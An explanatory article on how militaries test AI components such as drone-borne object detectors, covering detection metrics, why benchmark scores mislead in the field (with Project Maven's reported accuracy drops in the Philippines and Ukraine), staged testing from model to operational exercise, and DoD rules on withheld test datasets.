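# Testing AI components within larger military operational systems

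## What is being tested when AI is part of a military system?

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about a system under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, missiles and radios this way before issuing them to units. They now also have to test equipment in which a trained model does part of the job, such as detecting vehicles in video or sorting radio signals. The model gets its input from a sensor, runs on a particular processor and sends its output over a data link, and that output has an effect only if somebody acts on it. A test can cover one of these parts or all of them together, and the meaning of a good result depends on which were tested.

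A hypothetical drone carries a camera, and an object detector (a model trained to find and label things in images) searches the video for mobile missile launchers. The detector scores each candidate, and the drone transmits a detection when the score passes a set threshold. Command software displays the detection as a symbol on a map, beside reports from other sources. An officer looks at the symbol, perhaps opens the picture behind it, and decides whether to act, for instance by sending a second drone for a closer look or by ordering a strike.

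The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the US Department of the Air Force, lists Maven among the few cases its committee knew of AI in a major Air Force programme. In Maven's case, the service had added the AI after fielding the original system, outside the usual acquisition process.

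Much of the detailed public guidance on such testing comes from the US Department of Defense, which has gone by two names since 2025. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth floated "Department of War" that August (Shane, 2025, *Trump, Hegseth float renaming Defense Department to Department of War*), and the administration now uses it. Congress has not adopted the change, and *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) found no renaming provision in either of the rival bills that the House and Senate produced in December 2026. The testing rules also use "Department of Defense", so that name is more convenient to keep.

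### From the model to the force

The model at the centre of the drone system is a mathematical function whose parameters come from training. Testers can run it on stored images without a drone. At this level, the model fails by not recognising things, such as a launcher standing in snow when the training images came from a desert, or one covered by a net that no training image contained. The National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data, and pointed out that a wrong label could inform a targeting decision. Tests of the model alone are comparatively cheap to repeat. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US forces, wanted a way to assess new models continuously against "mission-specific benchmarks".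 A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data on which testers score a model apart from any system.

The AI component is the model and the software that runs it, and it does one job within a larger system. The component can have new faults even if the model is good. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small processor, which can change its outputs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, directs testers to consider that effect. The software may also resize images differently than the developers did in training, or someone may set the threshold too high.

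The AI-enabled system consists of all the AI components, other software, hardware, data links, procedures and operators that the force deploys. The overall result can be wrong even when the detector correctly identifies a launcher. A slow link may deliver the detection after the launcher has driven off. An error in the drone's position can put the symbol on the wrong side of a river. If two drones film the same launcher, the command software may show two launchers. After an hour of false alarms, the officer may stop opening the pictures.

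The force that uses the system also affects whether a mission succeeds. Suppose every part works to specification, but the headquarters has one officer on shift and forty detections waiting, or the nearest aircraft needs fifty minutes to arrive and the launchers move every thirty. The mission would still fail, and no change to the detector would prevent that.

These boundaries are partly a matter of convention. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish three nested levels for AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory. The levels are the model, the agent (the model plus the memory, tools and control software around it) and the deployed system, which also includes the operators and their organisation. They observe that fielding such a system changes who decides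 what and who talks to whom, so the combined performance of people and machines can change even when the technology stays the same. The same seems true when a headquarters receives a drone with a detector.

The Department of Defense manual's glossary uses the term "AI-enabled system" loosely, for any software, tool or hardware that operates "in whole or in part, using AI". A contractor who reports results for an "AI-enabled system" may therefore have tested a single program in isolation, so readers have reason to check what was tested in each case.

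### Learned behaviour and coded logic

Some AI consists of rules that programmers wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this "procedural AI" and treats it as "just software" for testing purposes. If the launcher finder followed a rule such as "flag any vehicle longer than ten metres with eight wheels", a tester could read the rule, try vehicles just under and just over ten metres, and trace a failure to a line of code.

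A learned detector has no such line. Developers show the model many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual ones generally have no plain meaning. Training also involves chance, so a second run on the same data can produce a different model, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested.

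The more troublesome difference is in how the system behaves between the tested points. Testers measure an aircraft at chosen speeds and altitudes and assume that it behaves smoothly in between. Physics predicts where that assumption fails, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that no theory does this for most machine learning. A small change in the image can flip the output, and failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of use instead of concentrated at the extremes. The guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search actively for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next trial.

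### Counting a detector's mistakes

A yes-or-no question has only four possible outcomes. Suppose testers show the drone's detector 10,000 still frames, of which 100 contain a launcher. The numbers below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in frame | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No launcher in frame | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
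| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right: 80 / 278, or 29%.
- **Recall**, which sensor engineers call probability of detection, is the share of launchers that the detector finds: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- **False-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of launcher-free frames that set off an alert: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.

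Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics when targets are rare. A detector that never raised an alert would score 99% on the same frames, higher than the one in the table, without finding any targets. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack and is almost perfectly accurate.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the targets are. If only 10 of the 10,000 frames contain launchers, the same detector, with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, finds 8 of them and raises about 200 false alarms. Its precision falls from 29% to about 4%. A test set with many launchers will therefore overstate the precision an officer can expect over mostly empty country.

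Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launchers, and lowering it does the reverse. Developers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (0.42 for the detector in the table). F1 gives the two equal weight, but according to the guidebook, commanders would not do so for most real missions. A missed launcher may destroy a town, while a false alarm may take a minute of the officer's time or, if nobody checks it, lead to the deaths of a lorry's crew. Which error is worse depends on how the rest of the system handles the detector's output, so testers need to agree on the weighting with the people who will use the system.

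Counting whole frames keeps the arithmetic simple. A real detector draws boxes around objects, and there is no obvious way to count the boxes it correctly did not draw, so engineers often count false alarms per image or per hour instead.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire tests

Developmental tests take place during design to find faults and check that the product meets its technical specifications. They range from tests of single components to tests of combined hardware and software. The contractor does some of them and the government's programme test team does others. In the US Air Force, the Air Force Test Center does much of the work. For the drone, a developmental tester might measure recall on labelled images, measure it again on the drone's own processor, and then time how long a detection takes to cross the link.

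Government testers often have to evaluate AI models that they did not build and do not know in detail, unlike commercial developers, who usually test their own. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2024 paper in a test and evaluation journal, gives this separation between developer and tester as a reason why many methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for US defence programmes.

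Operational tests check whether the system can do its mission when typical users operate it under realistic combat conditions. Each US military department has an independent operational test agency that runs these tests and reports to the head of the service, not to the programme building the system. In an operational test of the drone, an ordinary unit would fly it over ground the operators had not rehearsed on, while an opposing force hid launchers and set out dummies, and an ordinary officer would make the decisions.

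In a live-fire test, testers attack a system equipped as it would be for combat or, if it is a weapon, fire it at realistic targets. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the threats include cyberattack, jamming, lasers and microwaves as well as bullets and missiles. The programme manager names the organisations that run these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is outside the military services, monitors and reports independently on operational and live-fire testing for systems on an oversight list.

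The Air Force traditionally ran developmental and operational testing one after the other. An aircraft that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went to the units. The National Academies committee judged that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers keep retraining models as conditions change, so testing has to continue too.

US testers sum up their findings in four verdicts, and the Department of Defense instruction defines each one:

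- **Operational effectiveness** is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, including against an enemy who interferes.
- **Operational suitability** is the degree to which a force can put the system into the field and keep it working there. It takes in reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the human interface.
- **Survivability** is the degree to which the system and its users can live through an attack and resume the mission.
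- **Lethality** is the degree to which a weapon can destroy or disable its target, and the assessment includes damage beyond the target.

Lethality applies only to offensive systems, so an unarmed version of the drone would get three verdicts. Effectiveness is a property of the unit, at the level of the force. The detector's 80% recall affects it but doesn't determine it, because the unit may find less than 80% of the launchers when the link drops out, or more if the drone passes over each place several times.

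### From results to a decision

Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended real-world use. The US definitions in the instruction concern simulations. There, verification means checking whether a simulation matches its developer's description, and validation means checking whether it represents the real world well enough for the intended purpose. The same distinction applies to equipment. If the contract demands 80% recall on an agreed set of images, the results in the table above verify the detector. Validation would mean checking whether finding launchers in single frames helps an officer whose enemy drives only at night. Machine-learning developers also speak of a "validation dataset", but they mean data for tuning a model during development, so good performance on it is not validation in the military sense.

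An assurance case sets out the reasoning that leads from test results to confidence in the fielded system. Richard and colleagues describe its three parts. The claim is what must hold, for example that in daylight over open ground the drone and its crew will report at least eight in ten launchers within two minutes. The evidence is what testers have observed, such as 200 passes over a desert range. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and people leave it out most easily. The 200 passes involved one version of the software, one crew, one kind of terrain and one way of scoring. If the units will get a newer version and fly over farmland, somebody has to explain why the desert results still count. Richard and colleagues warn that without this explanation, a programme appears assured but rests on an unexamined inference. Safety engineers have developed assurance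 cases furthest and build them in much more detail than this.

Richard and colleagues also distinguish three acts that people conflate in everyday talk of "passing a test". Testing generates data about how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The third act is deciding whether to field the system. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, makes this decision by weighing the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule.

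The decision to field a system may properly go against the evaluation. Testers may record that the drone's crew missed one launcher in three, and evaluators may conclude that this falls short of the requirement to find eight in ten. The authority may still field the drone because the units have no other means of finding launchers. It may also reject a drone that met every requirement if each one ties up too many people. In the US system, the test reports inform the decision and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation advises on it, but the official in charge of the acquisition makes it.

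## Why does a good benchmark score not show that the system will work?

A benchmark score is a model's average result over the images in a test set. It estimates how the model would do on more images from the same source, so its value for a campaign depends on how closely that source matches the campaign. Even with a close match, the score doesn't account for how rare the targets are, what happens to a detection after the model makes it, how engineers altered the model to fit the drone, or whether labelling images is the job the unit needs done.

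### Test images and the field

Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in desert daylight and 30% in snow. On a test set with 98 desert images for every two snow images, its recall is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 94%. In a snowy winter campaign, its recall is 30%. Adding another 100,000 desert images to the test set would make the 94% more precise but would not improve the estimate for snow.

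Those numbers are invented, but something similar happened in Project Maven. Much of what is public about its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms became good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy then fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, gives an earlier success rate of 70% in Afghanistan.

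In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The team gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores recovered, but Manson pointed out that retraining takes time, a delay that matters most in the opening days of a war.

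Bloomberg also published a comparison of Maven with soldiers, which York repeated in the Kyiv Independent (York, 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% figures and adds that the human analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. A much earlier report, reprinted by UAS Vision, covers Maven's first field trial in December 2017.

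| Conditions | Published figure for Maven | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of the 2017 trial | about 60% | UAS Vision |
| The same trial, just over a week and several software updates later | about 80% | UAS Vision |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery (reported 2024) | about 60%, against 84% for soldiers | York |
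| Tanks in snow (reported 2024) | 30% | York |

The figures in the table can't be read as a trend, because the reports variously call them accuracy, success rates and detection scores, and don't explain whether false detections count against the score or how many images the testers used. The drops within a single account are more informative than comparisons between rows. For years the team also struggled to judge the algorithms, partly because, Manson said, it had no baseline for humans doing the same work. The team has collected large numbers of images of Chinese vessels since 2023, but Manson, who gave no percentage, said that ship recognition is still less accurate than anyone would want.

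Changing the camera angle can reduce a model's accuracy as much as changing the country. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a December 2021 account by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force of a test of an experimental target-recognition model. The model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then switched to another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The model was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

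Simpson had good reason to find the model's confidence more worrying than its errors. If the model's scores were near 0.9, an alert threshold of 0.8 would have let most of the mistakes through. Developers can use a benchmark to check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but the result also holds only for data like the benchmark's.

Simpson attributed the problem to unsuitable training data, but better data can be hard to get. A carmaker can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images. If they use the same image generator to build the test set, the test images will have the same errors as the training images.

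### Rare targets

A test set can match the theatre image for image and still mislead if it has the wrong proportion of targets. Developers have good reason to include many targets, since a set with only ten launchers would measure recall very badly. The price, as the earlier launcher count showed, is an inflated precision. The general formula uses prevalence, the share of images that contain a target:

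precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and show it 10,000 images.

| Images with a target | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a balanced benchmark) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | about 200 | 4% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half its alarms in the last row to be genuine. At that rate, the balanced benchmark's 5,000 empty images would produce only four or five false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably, so testers who care about rare targets need many more empty images.

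Low precision is tolerable in some systems. An officer who spends a minute on each of the 209 alarms in the last row will find the nine launchers in about three and a half hours, while looking through all 10,000 images at ten seconds each would take 28 hours. The same detector would be useless and dangerous in a system that launched a missile at every alarm.

Published field figures suggest that false alarms remain a burden. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, one pass over a sector 30 kilometres square would produce 9,000 incorrect detections. The review doesn't give the number of correct detections, so readers can't calculate Maven's precision from it.

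University of Maryland geographers built a model to find artillery craters in satellite images of farmland in eastern Ukraine. It found 56% of the craters, and 43% of its detections were right. For craters larger than 60 square metres, the figures rose to 89% and 72%. The same model would have scored far higher on a test set of mostly large craters.

### Errors along a chain

A detection is useful only if several later steps also succeed. For example, the detector has to find the launcher, the drone has to fix its position, the link has to deliver the report in time, the command software has to match the report to the right track, and the officer has to make the right decision. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the system fails on nearly one launcher in four even though every component scores well.

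Errors are independent if a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Often they aren't independent. For example, smoke that hides half a launcher from the detector may also spoil the position fix. If each of the five steps really achieves 95%, the chain would succeed 95% of the time if all the steps failed on the same launchers. If their failures never coincided, 5 × 5% of launchers would be lost and the chain would succeed 75% of the time. Assuming independence gives about 77%, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

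The 95% figure is the shakier assumption, because component testers usually give each step clean input. A detector that finds the launcher but draws its box off-centre may pass its test and still send an inaccurate position to the next step, which was tested only on accurate ones. Rough conditions can also lower every step's success rate at once. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only a third of the time.

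Shared errors are much more harmful when one component is supposed to back up another. Two detectors that each miss 10% of launchers would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same launchers.

Recent tests of language models provide evidence on both points. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model was right on all sixteen tries, four for each variant. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.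 Across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries. A benchmark run once can't distinguish between the two.

A single model's failures on similar questions were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure, compared with the 77.4% expected if its results on the four variants were independent. Different models, however, tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a second model would have been a poor check on the first.

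Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so their scores describe performance on weak spots, not ordinary work. People made mistakes too, and one person working alone got 91% of the original questions right. None of the questions is military, but errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. This suggests that such models may also struggle to find camouflaged vehicles.

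### Fitting the model onto the drone

Developers usually measure benchmark scores on large computers with ample power. The National Academies committee noted that equipment in the field has tight limits on size, weight and power, and that processors and their configurations vary dramatically between Air Force platforms. The same detector may therefore have to be adapted differently for each aircraft.

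Engineers might store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which rounds it to one of 256 values. The rounding can move a detection's score from 0.51 to 0.49, and if the alert threshold is 0.50, the launcher no longer appears on the officer's map. They might reduce a frame from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, which shrinks a launcher from 40 pixels long to 10. Or they might process only every sixth frame to save power. The average loss of accuracy from such changes can be small but still fall mostly on distant, faint targets, which may be the ones the unit most needs to see.

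Testers can easily check much of this by running the benchmark images through the drone's own processor and comparing each output with the original model's. That doesn't test the camera, though. Manson told The Wire China that some maritime algorithms work from vessels with only one camera, where a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. A second camera would probably help those vessels more than a better model would.

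There is little public evidence on how much accuracy a model loses when it is moved to new hardware. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed an attempt to rework Maven algorithms to run on drones. The algorithms had searched for objects such as tanks in satellite imagery, and the team fed them a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels. They sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but Manson reported that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on these drones. She mentioned the difficulty of integrating AI with many types of drone, late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and companies that preferred their own algorithms. The case shows that moving a model to new hardware is hard, but with so many causes at once, it can't show how much of the trouble came from the hardware.

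### Scoring the wrong job

Maven's first users in Somalia had a problem that a score on still images would not have shown. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each frame of video separately. It would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the marker flickered on and off. The analysts found this distracting. The software also picked up everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

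At 30 frames a second, a detector with 80% recall per frame misses a visible object about six times every second. If the misses are independent, the chance of detecting the object in every frame for a full second is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. That recall is too low for a task that needs unbroken detection, but more than enough for sounding one alarm if a launcher appears anywhere in a ten-second pass.

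The Somalia software also shows that a system with a poor score can still do something useful. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. During a live raid, the same software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. An average over all objects gives that detection the same weight as the detection of a parked car.

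A benchmark's labels may not match the decision that the system supports. If a test set has only one label for tanks, a detector gets credit for marking a burnt-out wreck, but a gunner who trusts that marker wastes a shell on it. Deciding that a vehicle is hostile requires still more information. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing enemies from others requires "layers" of data. A recall figure for vehicles covers only one of those layers.

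A whole system can perform much better than its detector. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, the command software that combines its detections with many other sources and that US forces used against Iran in 2026. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used the software to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. Bloomberg was reporting 60% recognition at about the same time. The mediocre detector evidently did not prevent a large saving in labour, probably because the software also spared staff from moving information by hand between eight or nine systems. However, the comparison does not show what proportion of the targets were correct.

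Some newer Air Force experiments score plans instead of labels, which is closer to the mission. In the 2025 exercise DASH 2, software proposed which aircraft and weapon to use against a target. The U.S. Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human teams, and was about as accurate as people. In one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that the algorithms could still propose nonsensical options.

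The number of options generated is a poor measure of success here. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and a commander needs only one good plan per problem. The follow-up, DASH 3, provided a human baseline. People took about 19 minutes over their plans, and only 48% of the plans counted as viable and tactically valid (Breaking Defense, 2026). A colonel involved warned that the comparison with machines has many caveats. Even a plan rated valid has been judged only on paper, before an enemy has responded to it.

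### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still necessary because they are the cheapest way to reject bad models. A detector that can't find launchers in clear desert pictures is not worth flight-testing. *Point, click, destroy* reports that more than 1,500 Maven algorithms were narrowed to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and flight-testing that many candidates would hardly have been practical.

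Benchmark datasets also make comparisons fair. If two suppliers test their detectors on their own images, the difference between their scores may come from the images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes benchmark datasets as a standard basis for such comparisons. Its example is VEDAI, a set of aerial images for vehicle detection with varied backgrounds and deliberately small targets.

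Rankings can be fairly stable even when individual answers are not. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduced a benchmark for AI agents and compared the ranking on its public tasks with the ranking on tasks held back from publication. The two agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.87, meaning that roughly 93% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. Only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, but overall scores from different repetitions correlated at 0.98 or more. This supports using benchmarks to choose between models for similar work. The held-back tasks were about as difficult as the public ones, so the result is weaker evidence that a ranking would hold if conditions changed, for example from desert to snow.

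Benchmarks are most useful for catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one at something. A team that retrains its detector on snow images can rerun the desert images overnight to check whether desert performance has gotten worse. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force to be able to evaluate retrained models under both earlier and newly observed conditions. The desert score does not have to predict battlefield performance for this purpose, because only the change in the score matters.

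### Technology readiness levels

Even a field demonstration can lead a programme to overestimate how well an AI system will work. The Department of Defense has long graded new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the actual system has worked in an operational environment). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also do not explicitly account for data quality, transparency or users' trust in the system.

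The objection applies to Maven, where an algorithm that worked in Afghanistan could arguably have been given a high level under the scale's wording and would have kept it when moved to the Philippines. Keeping the same level in a new place is usually reasonable for a radio, but a learned detector's level is meaningful only together with the conditions in which it was earned. The levels are still useful for tracking engineering progress, such as whether a model runs on the aircraft at all. The problem arises when officials treat them as a forecast of performance.

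Browne and Bailey propose to add five criteria, each with a minimum standard that a system must meet before deployment:

- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- **Justified confidence:** test results across many conditions, including stressful ones, support trust in the system.
- **Governance:** someone is accountable for the system, controls its versions and monitors it after fielding.
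- **Data readiness:** the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission.
- **Human readiness:** operators have the training and procedures to use the system properly.

Data readiness and justified confidence are most relevant to the failures in the Philippines and in Simpson's test, since assessing either one involves checking which conditions the data covered. The proposal is less developed as a way to measure systems. Browne and Bailey concede that alignment is partly a normative judgement and that it is arguably impossible to assure completely. Without agreed thresholds, two assessors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a system had passed.

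## How are tests built up from the model to the whole system?

A test on stored images can cover a million cases overnight, but it leaves out the drone, the data link and the officer. An exercise with a real unit includes all three but may allow only a few dozen passes over a launcher. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy, since a method can examine huge numbers of situations only by simplifying them. Testers therefore start with many quick, simplified tests of small parts and use the results to choose fewer, more realistic tests of larger ones.

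### From the mission to the operational test

Before testing anything, the team defines the drone's mission and its operating envelope, the declared range of missions and conditions in which the force means to use it. The envelope might cover wheeled launchers, by day and at dusk, from heights of 1,000 to 3,000 metres, over desert, farmland and snow, with an officer checking every detection. The Department of Defense recommends that requirements also state which decisions the system has to make, what it must know to make them, and how to judge those decisions. Writing this down exposes requirements that nobody could test. For example, "Reliably find launchers" gives no number or conditions, so the contractor and the testers could disagree about whether the same result was good enough.

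Testers then rank the risks, because the envelope contains far more situations than any budget can cover. They list the ways the drone could fail and ask how likely and how harmful each one is. Mistaking a lorry for a launcher when the officer has ten seconds to decide would probably rank above a slightly late detection at noon. Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, such an assessment helps determine how much testing a system gets.

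Testers first measure the model alone on large batches of images. The results help later stages mainly by showing where more expensive tests would be wasted. If the detector finds nearly every launcher in the desert at noon and almost none in a blizzard, test flights in either condition would teach the team little. Flights at dusk would be more informative if the detector's results on dusk images are mixed.

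Next, testers run the model on the drone's own processor while a simulator feeds it images in real time. This shows whether compression has made the model less accurate and whether its results arrive in time. A detector that needs 0.04 seconds per image on a desktop computer might need 0.4 seconds on the drone. At 50 metres a second, the drone flies 20 metres in that time, so if the software pairs the detection with the drone's new position instead of its position when the image was taken, the symbol on the map will be 20 metres off.

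Joining the parts can produce faults that none of them has alone. Suppose a detection makes the drone bank for a closer look. The turn blurs the picture, the detector loses the launcher, the drone levels out, and the detector finds the launcher again. The camera, the detector and the autopilot could each have passed their own tests. The Department of Defense recommends joining parts gradually, for example the detector and its camera first, then everything the drone uses to perceive its surroundings, then the whole aircraft. Joining them gradually leaves fewer possible causes to check when a new fault appears.

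Testers can use a simulation of the whole drone to try situations that are too rare or dangerous to test in flight, such as losing the link just as two drones converge on the same launcher. Because the simulation can run faster than real time, it can cover trillions of scenarios, according to the guidebook. A slower version with officers at consoles shows whether they can keep up with the detections.

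On a test range, the drone encounters conditions that the simulation left out or got wrong, such as dust on the lens or heat shimmer. The testers still control what it encounters and know where every launcher stands, so they can score each pass exactly and repeat it. They give up much of that control in the operational test, which lets them see behavior that would not appear if they scripted both sides. For example, the opposing force may notice that the drone always arrives from the south and hide its launchers on north-facing slopes, or the officers may mute the alerts on a busy night.

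Testers also return to earlier stages when later results call for it. If the simulation predicted 80% recall at dusk but the range flights give 50%, the simulation probably models the light incorrectly, so the team should correct it and rerun the affected batches before flying again. Passing results between stages can be difficult. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* points out that different organisations run the contractor, developmental and operational tests, with different aims and levels of realism, and that programmes will need help to combine what they learn about a model.

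### Four datasets

For the stages that rely on stored data, the Department of Defense manual distinguishes four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning the settings of the training process | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the abilities and limits of the trained model | Yes, and the testers use the same set so that both sides measure consistently |
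| Independent test | Judging how the model would perform in operations | No |

Withholding the last set guards against a bias that can inflate scores even when the developer is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the detector, all with a true recall of 80%, and scores each one on 100 launchers. Chance alone typically moves each score by about four percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%, and the developer will choose that version. Its recall on launchers not used for scoring is still 80%.

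The independent set also differs in content. Testers draw on existing scenarios, such as the department's defence planning scenarios, and include erroneous inputs. Some of the images should resemble the training data and others should not. According to the manual, the set should also grow over time, which is useful because each use weakens it a little. If the testers report that the detector misses launchers parked beside barns, the developers will probably train the next version on images of launchers beside barns.

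No item in the independent set may appear in the other three. This rule is weaker for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different items but almost the same picture. Keeping whole flights or regions out of the training data is safer than setting aside individual frames. As a further check, the manual suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data.

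### Access to the vendor's model and data

To make that comparison, testers need the training data, which usually belong to the company that built the model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* notes that the Department of Defense may have no rights to the developer's data, and that the developer may not be allowed to see sensitive mission data that would improve the model.

Without access, testers can still run the withheld images through the model and count its errors, but they can't confirm that the images are new to it. Some may also be in the training data if the testers and the company bought pictures from the same satellite operator. The testers also can't check the training data for gaps, such as a lack of snow, and plan their flights accordingly. The Department of Defense warns that without a software copy of the vendor's system or the documents describing its interfaces,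 engineers may be unable to connect it properly to a simulator.

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, explored how to test systems when the testers know little or nothing about the algorithms. Such methods are needed, but a simpler remedy is to require access to the data and models in the contract. The Department of Defense manual lists what test organisations should ask for, including the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the settings used in training. It makes the programme manager responsible for getting testers the data and models they need. The government presumably has the most bargaining power before it signs, which is one reason to involve testers early.

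### Choosing the test cases

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers therefore have to choose a small number of cases, which they can do in several ways.

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors at once, following a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Suppose they want to know how dusk, height and a camouflage net affect the distance at which the drone first detects a launcher. With two levels for each factor, there are eight combinations, and they fly each one once. They can find the net's average effect by comparing the four passes with a net to the four without, because both groups have the same mix of light and height. The same eight passes give the effects of light and height. Changing one factor at a time would take 16 passes for the same precision,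 four as a baseline and four for each change. It would also miss interactions, such as a net that hides the launcher only from high up.

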